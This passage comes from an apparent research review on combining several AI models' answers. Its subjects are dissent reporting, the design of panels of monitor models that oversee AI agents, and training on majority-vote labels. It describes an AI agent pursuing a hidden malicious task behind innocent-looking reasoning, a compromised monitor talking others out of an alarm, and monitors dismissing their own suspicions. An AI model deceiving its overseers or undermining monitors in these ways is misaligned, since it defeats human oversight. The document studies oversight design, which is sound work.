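Dissent helped even when every member was wrong, though this effect was only just statistically significant. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that began in agreement, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. The disagreement apparently made members examine facts they would otherwise have skipped. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no such benefit, with 12% of divided groups and 24% of united ones choosing correctly.

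In the contract example, a mistaken dissent could help in the same way. If one model answered 45 days and gave a bad reason, the company might reread the contract and find the amendment. But members of a human group can question one another, while the reader of a dissent report has only the report and may not have time to investigate.

Getting more facts into a discussion does not guarantee a better decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, told to draw out every member and track the pros and cons. These groups shared more information than groups without a facilitator, but their decisions were not significantly better. Decisions did improve with a model as facilitator in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, so the effect may depend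 on the task or on how the model intervenes.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

US intelligence agencies routinely record dissent, but one case shows how little effect this can have. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war, the agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons programmes. In its *Key Judgments* (2002), most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

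The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed in a two-paragraph "alternative view". It argued that the evidence did not make a compelling case and that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. It cited the quantities Iraq wanted, how Iraq tested the tubes, the lack of secrecy around the purchases, and technical experts at the Department of Energy who considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges. The first paragraph of the key judgments directs readers to this dissent. INR's other objection, that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious", was harder to find. It appeared in an annex on page 84, sixty pages after the reports themselves.

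The public did not see these dissents before the war. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the classified estimate with the version the CIA released a week before the vote. The public version left out the dissents of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. Where agencies had disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts assess". It also turned several judgments into statements of fact by deleting "we judge" or "we assess". Members of Congress could consult the classified version, but few read all of it.

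Waas (2006) reported in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* that President George W. Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the dissent of INR and the Energy Department on the tubes. The administration continued to make its case for war, and the United States invaded in March 2003.

Officials later played down the dissent. In the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003), Rice, the national security adviser, called the objection about uranium "a kind of a standard INR footnote" and said such footnotes appeared "all the time". She also said that INR had not dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although its alternative view did. A week later, in the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), an official read much of the alternative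 view aloud, then pointed out that INR was only one of six agencies. Counting agencies in this way amounts to a majority vote after the fact and ignores the technical expertise behind INR's view of the tubes.

The dissent may have influenced Secretary of State Colin Powell, whose own department had written it. According to Rice, Powell left the uranium claim out of his speech to the United Nations and acknowledged the disagreement about the tubes. She suggested that INR's reservations were a likely reason he left the claim out, but she also said he had cut much else because it did not make the case strongly enough.

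Recording dissent could not have exposed every error in the estimate. The key judgments contain no dissent from the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. According to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), no such weapons had been found by the time a Senate committee concluded that the estimate had overstated or gone beyond the evidence.

### False balance, overload and invented dissent

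A dissent report can also make a weak minority look stronger than it is. Two answers side by side, each with a fluent explanation, can seem equally likely even if four models chose one and a single model chose the other. Printing the vote count helps, but the count can overstate the case for the majority when models share errors. Adding the panel's record on similar questions would be more informative, for example that the lone member was right in 14% of past splits. A company can calculate that figure only if it has checked which answer was right in enough of those splits.

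Readers also learn to skip dissents that appear often, much as Rice treated footnotes as routine. If He and colleagues' panel had attached a note to every split, notes would have appeared on 39% of all its answers and 55% of its GSM8K answers. A system could show fewer notes by highlighting a dissent only when it would change what the user does and includes a reason the user can check. The 60-day answer meets both conditions. But the system would need some way to judge which dissents matter, and it may hide a correct one, so the rest should stay available on request.

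The number of dissents means even less if the system creates them. Some designs tell one model to disagree so that the panel considers another view. That model will object whether the majority is right or wrong, so its vote is no evidence against the majority. Every report from such a panel will show at least one objection, and a reader who does not know about the instruction cannot tell whether an objection is real.

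Roles that merely encourage independence may cause a milder version of this problem. In He and colleagues' experiment, one model was told to be a rigorous auditor and resist conformity. It was the lone dissenter in six of the nine cases where their classifier wrongly overturned the majority. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the cause may have been the model rather than its role.

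Invented perspectives can also be inaccurate. *The Empty Chair* (2025), a paper on using language models to voice views missing from a policy discussion, cites earlier findings that models portray minority perspectives less accurately than others and often caricature them.

An assigned dissenter can still be useful for the arguments it finds. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which assigning a devil's advocate improved human groups' decisions, though they note that the more structured discussion may have been the cause. Results with language models are mixed. In the HiddenBench experiments, an adversarial member helped GPT-4.1 and badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a model told to object points to a real amendment, the company can still verify the clause. The report should label the objection as assigned and leave it out of the vote count.

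## Panels that check AI work

A panel that checks another AI system's work usually has to approve the work or raise an alarm, and its two possible mistakes are rarely equally serious. A false alarm may take ten minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed problem may let an AI agent delete a company's records. The panel should therefore consider how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how often it is right. If only one monitor on the panel notices a real problem, a majority vote overrules that correct minority and approves the work.

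### One alarm out of three

Suppose three monitor models review every action of an AI agent. Each flags 60% of bad actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the monitors err independently. The last column assumes 10,000 actions, 1% of them bad.

| Alarms needed | Problems caught | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms in 9,900 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 93.6% | 27.1% | 2,683 |
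| Two (majority) | 64.8% | 2.8% | 277 |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 10 |

If any alarm is enough, a problem gets through only when all three monitors miss it, which happens 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. Compared with a majority vote, this rule catches about 29 more of the 100 problems and raises about 2,400 more false alarms. It is therefore the better rule if missing a problem is worse than raising about 84 false alarms, which would take a reviewer about 14 hours to check at ten minutes each. A majority vote is better than requiring all three monitors to agree if a miss is worse than about six false alarms.

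More generally, let π be the share of actions that are bad and C the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms. Acting when exactly j monitors raise an alarm is worthwhile if

C > ((1 − π)/π) · P(j alarms | harmless) / P(j alarms | bad).

If 1% of actions are bad, the company should check an action that only one monitor flags when a miss does more than 83.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (99 × 0.243/0.288). If 10% are bad, this threshold falls to 7.6. With 1% bad and a miss more than about 1,130 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should check every action, even when no monitor objects.

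If only one of the three monitors raises an alarm, the probability of a problem rises from 1% to just 1.2%, because the lack of alarms from the other two almost cancels it. Two alarms raise the probability to 14%, and three raise it to 69%. Acting on a lone alarm can still make sense because the possible loss is so large, but the response can be mild. For example, a system might have a person glance at the action after one alarm and stop the agent after three.

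### How much agreement a committee should require

Economists have also studied this trade-off. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), a committee accepts a project if enough members approve it. Requiring more approvals rejects more bad projects but also more good ones. Blocking an action whenever any panel member raises an alarm corresponds to requiring unanimous approval.

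Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best in the special case where members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and where a project picked at random breaks even on average. The three monitors fail the first condition, since each misses 40% of problems but flags only 10% of harmless actions. The second holds only if a miss is exactly 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

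The required number of approvals should also rise as a committee grows, though by less than the number of members added. A larger panel of monitors should therefore not keep acting on every lone alarm. Ten independent monitors with the same error rates would flag 65% of harmless actions if one alarm were enough. Requiring two alarms would catch 99.8% of problems and flag 26% of harmless actions, which is better on both counts than requiring one alarm from three monitors.

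The rules also differ in how many monitor runs they need. If all three monitors must raise an alarm, the system can run them one at a time and stop at the first one that doesn't, so a harmless action needs 1.1 runs on average. If one alarm is enough, the system can stop early only after an alarm, so a harmless action needs 2.7 runs on average.

### When monitors miss the same problems

These figures hold only if the monitors make errors independently, which earlier sections showed is unrealistic for language models. Suppose the three monitors act as copies of one another on half of all actions and independently on the rest. Each still catches 60% of problems, but the share that at least one catches falls from 93.6% to 76.8%.

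A unanimous alarm also becomes less convincing when the monitors can share a mistake. The probability of a problem after three alarms falls from 69% to about 8%, which is lower than the 14% when only two of the three monitors raise an alarm. Two alarms are stronger evidence because the monitors can split two to one only when they are acting independently, whereas three monitors that agree may be repeating the same mistake.

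In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) proved a similar result for approvals. If models' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a smaller majority.

They also tested how much the choice of threshold matters. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions about common misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates and the correlations between models on half of the items, then chose the number of approvals to require and measured the resulting losses on the other half. The loss counted both accepting bad items and rejecting good ones, and they tried five different weights for accepting bad items.

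| How the committee set its threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, including measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from taking into account how serious each kind of mistake is. Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 units. A developer who knows roughly how serious each kind of mistake is can get much of the benefit without a detailed model of shared errors, at least on familiar kinds of work. The test items came from the same benchmarks as the items used for estimation, and a new kind of misconduct could have very different error rates.

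Running one model several times barely helped. The errors in repeated votes had a median correlation of 1.00 in Li and Hai's statistical model, and taking the majority vote of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.1 on the table's scale.

### Judges that resemble the model they check

A monitor can share errors with the system it checks, as well as with other monitors. If it makes the same error as the system, it will approve the mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured each model's actual accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

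They measured the similarity of two models by how often the models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

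All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a judge, but Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

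Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across companies. The evidence that similarity causes lenient judging is only correlational, because researchers have no good way to make one model less similar to another without changing its ability. The judges were also small or mid-sized open models from 2024, and similarity had a larger effect among the smaller ones.

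A monitor's average catch rate can be a misleading guide to how well it will work on a panel. A monitor that catches 60% of problems overall might catch far fewer of those produced by a model like itself. Three such monitors could all miss the same problem, and the panel would then miss it even if a single flag were enough to raise an alarm.

### Unanimity in juries

Unlike most monitoring systems, criminal courts generally treat a false alarm as worse than a miss. They would rather acquit a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one, a principle that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* traces to a maxim of the English jurist William Blackstone. Requiring a unanimous verdict seems to serve this priority. If each juror had a 30% chance of voting to convict an innocent defendant, twelve independent jurors would all do so in fewer than one in a million such trials.

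*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this reasoning can fail when jurors consider how their votes will count. Under a unanimity rule, one juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with evidence of innocence may reason that if all the others vote guilty, they must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and may therefore vote guilty too. If every juror reasons this way, a unanimous guilty verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

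For example, suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and the jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror could do better by voting differently, jurors with evidence of innocence still vote guilty 31% of the time on a jury of three and 82% on a jury of twelve. The jury of three convicts 14.1% of innocent defendants, and the jury of twelve convicts 20.7%. Each acquits about half of the guilty. If the required share of guilty votes is below 100%, both error rates approach zero as the jury grows.

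The result depends on how the jury works. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for mistrials or limited communication among jurors. Under some conditions, honest voting is then an equilibrium, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Supporters of unanimity also argue that it makes jurors discuss the case more thoroughly. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity apparently promotes discussion less well than some people had thought.

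A system that approves an action only if no monitor raises an alarm creates the same incentive. A monitor that knows this rule could reason that its alarm matters only when the others found nothing, and dismiss its own suspicion. Language models may not reason this way, but developers can easily avoid the risk by not telling monitors how the system counts alarms.

### Panels that judge a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026; extended version of a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on panels in oversight. The experiment tests a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, in which two copies of a capable model argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. In the debates described earlier, by contrast, the panel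 members argued among themselves.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds. The judges chose a statement and gave their confidence both before and after reading the debate. The analysis covered 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 from models.

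Individual human judges who only read a debate were right 41.3% of the time before it and 57.6% afterwards. When a single adviser argued for one answer and took questions, judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The researchers then sorted 216 of the people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. A plain majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, also a gain of 19.4 points. Weighting made only two more groups correct at each stage, so the improvement came from reading the debate, not from the weighting.

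Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy further. In groups of two to four, individual accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after three to ten minutes of discussion, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Panels of models produced different results. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were also given different demographic personas.

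| Panel | What the figures count | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges, majority vote | Panel decisions | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three uniform judges, weighted vote | Panel decisions | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Three uniform judges, agreement required | Panel decisions | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three uniform judges, agreement not required | Individual judgments | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
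| Seven uniform judges, agreement not required | Individual judgments | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, agreement not required | Individual judgments | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, agreement not required | Individual judgments | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Most of these figures are near 50% because of how the researchers set up the panels. They used prompts to give each model judge a true or a false belief about the general topic. In half of the panels, most judges had the true belief, and in the other half, most had the false one. The figures therefore do not show how often ordinary panels would be wrong.

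Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Nearly all of the drop was in panels where most judges had the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Scoring could account for most of the overall drop, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and 4.1% of panels failed to agree. A real system could instead send those cases to a person.

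The judges' individual decisions are clearer evidence of pressure to agree. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time when the panel did not have to agree and 53.8% when it did. For judges in the majority, the rates were 8.2% and 5.1%, respectively.

In uniform panels that did not have to agree, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a right answer more often than minority judges with the false belief abandoned a wrong one. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. The judges with the true belief gave way more often even though they had reported higher confidence. The difference in panels of three is not statistically significant on its own.

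The pattern reversed in mixed panels. In panels of seven, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but half of that gain only restored accuracy the judges had lost by reading the debate. The figures also count individual judgments, which become more accurate whenever judges adopt the view of a majority that is usually right. A vote before the discussion might have produced the same gain, but Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels. They also cannot separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the personas.

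The most serious limitation is that prompts set the judges' beliefs. Each judge had instructions to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept or gave up a false belief may therefore have been following its instructions. The judges' confidence also came mostly from the prompt, since it depended about three times as much on whether an answer fitted the assigned belief as on whether it was right.

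As judges without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% after it, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. The study tested these judges only individually, so it is unclear whether panels of models with their own, mostly correct, beliefs would also lose correct minority views.

### Monitors that discuss what they saw

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that seeking agreement can improve monitoring. They used one small model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first gave its own answer, and then the three exchanged very short messages, usually until they agreed on a number.

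In the monitoring test, the models read 50 records of an AI agent doing office work. In 25 of them, the agent was also pursuing a hidden malicious task and showed false reasoning that looked innocent. The models rated each record from 0 (no concern) to 10 (certainly harmful). On the malicious records, the score that three models agreed on was, on average, more accurate than the mean of their first scores. With all groups combined, the agreed scores were more accurate on 19 of the 25 records.

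Discussion also beat averaging on three other tasks: estimating the number of disks in a jar, reviewing research papers and forecasting World Cup results. But discussion brought no gain when the researchers used three copies of one model, which they tried only on the disks and the papers. In three of the four tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed group's agreed answers. That model was Google's for the disks and the football, and Anthropic's for the papers, so a user could not easily have known in advance which to choose.

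The monitoring study doesn't show that discussion is better than acting whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, because it compared discussion only with averaging. Averaging is a poor way to combine alarms, since low scores from two monitors can dilute the score of one that has found the problem. On a malicious record, the highest of the three scores is always at least as accurate as their average.

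The harmless records were also too easy to be a good test of false alarms. No monitor rated any of them above 5, so a rule that flagged a record whenever any monitor's first score was above 5 would have raised no false alarms. The published averages do not show how many of the malicious records this rule would have caught.

### When seeking agreement lowers accuracy

For a panel that acts on any alarm, the effect of discussion depends mainly on which lone alarms it silences. Return to the three independent monitors, with 1% of actions bad. Let t be the probability that discussion silences a correct lone alarm and f the probability that it silences a false one, and suppose it changes nothing else. Discussion then saves money only if

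C < 83.5 · f / t.

If discussion silences correct and false alarms equally often, it has the same effect as sometimes using a majority vote, and the break-even point stays where a miss is about 84 times as bad as a false alarm. At the rates Carro and colleagues measured in uniform panels of three (t = 25.8%, f = 17.7%), discussion does harm once a miss is more than 57 times as bad. At the rates for mixed panels of three (t = 18.7%, f = 25.8%), the limit rises to 115 times. These numbers are only illustrations, because the rates come from judges with assigned beliefs who were choosing between two statements.

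Seeking agreement is most likely to make oversight worse when missing a problem would do serious harm and only one monitor has noticed it. The danger is greater if the monitors are copies of one model, if the system treats a failure to agree as approval, or if the other monitors cannot check what the lone monitor found. Discussion is more useful when the monitors are different models, when each has seen part of the evidence, or when false alarms are expensive, such as when each one shuts down a factory.

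A system can record each monitor's verdict before any discussion, then let the discussion add or explain alarms but not withdraw them. This keeps some of the benefit of discussion without losing alarms that only one monitor raised. It also prevents a single compromised monitor from persuading the others to withdraw an alarm, although that monitor could still overwhelm the reviewers with false ones.

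## Using the majority answer as a training signal

A vote normally leaves the model unchanged, so a correct answer that loses today can still win when someone asks again. But some researchers train models on their own majority answers, because human-checked answers are expensive and often don't exist for new problems. A correct minority answer is then not only left out of the final result, but the model also becomes less likely to produce it again.

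### From vote to reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, *test-time reinforcement learning*. The model trains on the same unlabelled questions that it has to answer:

1. The model answers a question many times, 64 in most of their experiments.
2. A program takes the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
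4. Training adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely.
5. The updated model answers the question again, and a new vote sets a new label.

An answer with 31 of the 64 votes can receive a reward of zero, the same as an answer with one vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method discards every answer outside the majority, however good its reasoning.

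### How a small lead grows

Suppose one model answers the contract question with 30 days 55% of the time and with the correct 60 days 45% of the time. The majority answer is usually 30, so training usually rewards 30. If each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^0.5 (about 1.65), three updates that reward 30 raise its odds against 60 from 1.22 to 2.02, then 3.32, then 5.48. The table also shows what happens if the correct answer starts with the 55% share.

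| Updates | Right answer's share, starting at 45% | Right answer's share, starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 33.2% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After ten updates in the first case, a new set of 64 answers would contain no correct answer about 70% of the time. At-least-one-correct accuracy has therefore fallen too, and a better aggregation rule can't recover the correct answer from a set that doesn't contain it.

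He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Minority Sentinel*, derived this multiplication in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Training weighs the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. The best trade-off multiplies the rewarded answer's odds by e^(1/β), so the example uses β = 2. In real training, each update makes only part of this change. The paper proves that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely.

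Luck in the first vote can decide which answer that is. "60 days" starts with a 45% share, so with 63 samples, which rules out a tie, it would win the first vote about 21% of the time. One update would then raise its share to 57%, making it the favourite. If it lost, its share would drop to 33%, and its chance of winning the second vote would be below 1%.

### Why training on unchecked answers often helps

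The method often works well. Zuo and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Wang and colleagues later tested the same method on five small models and six benchmarks, scoring each model at the end of training rather than at its best checkpoint. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three.

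One reason for the gains is that the majority is right on many questions. On those questions, training makes each single answer more likely to match the majority. The improved model can then produce better labels in the next round, so its single answers can become more accurate than the original majority vote. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers were more than 20 points more accurate after training than its majority vote over 16 answers had been before.

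Many rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose 11 of 64 answers agree on a wrong label, four are right, and the other 49 are different wrong answers. Training wrongly rewards the 11 and fails to reward the four, but it correctly gives the other 49 a reward of zero, so 77% of the rewards are accurate. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training on AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were right but 92% of the rewards were. The contract example has only two possible answers, so a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

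The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because, as *TRUER* (2026) warns, correct zeros can hide false positive rewards. In the example with 64 answers, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Those rewards can also have a large effect. In GRPO, the training algorithm that most of these experiments use, each rewarded answer gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of answers that get the reward. The weight is 2.2 when 11 of 64 answers match the label and 0.33 when 90% do, so each answer in a weak majority affects the model more than each answer in a strong one.

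Part of the improvement may have little to do with which answers are right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that weak mathematics was not the main reason for its low score on the easiest questions. Its replies to those questions averaged 2,339 tokens (fragments of text), not far below the limit of 3,072. After training on them, it averaged 624 tokens and scored 71.2%. It had probably learned, among other things, to finish its answer in the expected form, which a model can learn from wrong labels as well as from right ones.

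An experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and its accuracy on two other sets of mathematics problems still rose. Their explanation is that training makes a model more confident in general, which helps on any problem where its most common answer is right.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

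Wang and colleagues recorded the opposite outcome when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of its majority answers were right. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Because accuracy started at only 0.8%, the run mainly shows that a model can become unanimous without becoming correct. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, majority training cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

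Longer training can also undo early gains. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems, once with majority labels and once with correct ones. The two versions improved at a similar rate at first. Then the majority-trained model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. The most stable settings they found delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates but didn't prevent it.

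Training on only 32 or 128 problems avoided the collapse for the 600 updates they tried, whereas training on 512 or more always led to it. They therefore consider the method safe for small sets of test questions. The AIME 2025 run does not necessarily contradict this, because the two experiments scored the model on different problems. Wang and colleagues used the problems it had trained on. In the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, the gains were on other problems and the labels on the training problems stayed wrong, so a user who wanted answers to the training problems would not have benefited.

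*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems to see when the right answers disappeared. Early in training, the majority answer to a hard problem often changes between updates, and the right answer still gets some of the votes, until one answer takes over. On MATH-500 problems that a small Llama model ended up getting wrong more often, or never got right, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing and 3.3% after it had settled. The model rarely recovered on problems that reached this state. One reason is that the GRPO weight falls to zero when every sample agrees, so nothing pushes the model away from its answer.

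Across three models and two benchmarks, Lin and colleagues classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. The comparison seems uneven, because "learned" covers only problems that the model could not solve at all before. Still, average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at more than half of the problems. The Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% after training, although 53.8% of the problems were degraded. The model must still have solved some of the degraded problems at least some of the time, because the other 46.2% could not account for all of that accuracy. Degradation was much rarer in the strongest of the three models, at 0.8% of MATH-500 problems.

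A model can lose minority answers even on questions outside its training set. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC. The accuracy of its single answers rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems on which at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. The trained model is therefore slightly better for a user who takes one answer, but worse for a system that collects many answers and has a good way of choosing among them.

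### Withholding and softening the reward

One remedy is to reward the majority answer only when its lead is clear. Yan and colleagues require the leading answer to have at least 37.5% of the samples and lead by more than 12.5 percentage points. The 55–45 split in the contract example fails the second test, but samples vary. With 64 answers from that model, the rule would reward 30 days in about 37% of votes, 60 days in about 3%, and neither in the rest. Training would still move the model towards the wrong answer, but more slowly.

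The method also penalises an answer that appears in less than 12.5% of the samples if the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. These penalties almost always fell on wrong answers, but this is easy to achieve because most rare answers to a hard problem are wrong. The method could still penalise a correct answer that appears in one sample in ten, though the uncertainty test makes this somewhat less likely, because correct answers tended to come from more confident reasoning.

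The combined method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 16.8% with plain majority training to 26.9%, a gain of about three problems out of 30. With twice as many samples, the gain was 3.8 points. The combined method did worse than plain majority training with Qwen2.5-3B on a set of physics-based problems. Yan and colleagues think right answers in slightly different forms counted as different answers there, so few majorities were clear enough to earn a reward.

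While the majority answer is still changing, Lin and colleagues instead give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples. This would help the 60-day answer in the contract example, but not a correct answer that only a few samples give. It also rewards popular wrong answers. Used alone, this reward raised average accuracy in three models by 1.8 to 3.5 points over plain majority training.

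### Why a decisive wrong majority looks reliable

These remedies depend on signs of doubt, such as a narrow lead or a label that keeps changing. A model that consistently misreads a contract shows neither. Suppose it answers 30 days in 90% of samples. A rule that uses only the samples will reward that answer even if an overlooked amendment changed the term to 60 days, because agreement alone cannot show whether an answer is right.

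Other signals from the model, such as its uncertainty, can help on average if they separated right answers from wrong ones on earlier questions, but checking this requires the correct answers to those questions. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and designed their method to reduce only the harm from unlucky samples. The method prevented the fall on MMLU-Pro, where the same small model reached 45.3%, but collapsed on AIME 2025, as plain majority training did.

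### Checking answers with tools

Evidence from outside the model's own votes can distinguish the two cases. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each solution into a short program, then ran the program. In most of the main tests, a solution counted as five votes instead of one if its answer matched the program's output. Suppose 40 samples give a wrong answer and 16 give the right one. If two of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones match their programs' output, the right answer wins by 56 votes to 48, and training rewards it.

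Training on Liao and colleagues' weighted vote beat plain majority training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. They report that the share of false majorities rises sharply with difficulty, yet their checks changed the label less often on harder benchmarks, in 12.9% of cases on MATH-500, 10.8% on AMC and 5.4% on AIME 2024. This is probably because the weighted vote can only choose an answer that some sample gives, and on the hardest problems the samples may not include a correct one.

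The gain was much larger where a tool could reliably check the logic. On puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, training on the majority answer alone lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver to do the checking raised it to 78.5%.

The checker's quality matters because a bad one adds false votes. The usual checking model judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, and counting its approvals as extra votes worked better than discarding every solution it rejected. With a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters, a similarly small model averaged 14.3% accuracy, compared with 15.7% under plain majority training. That checker was told to recompute the result, but it often wrote a program that printed the answer from the solution it was checking.
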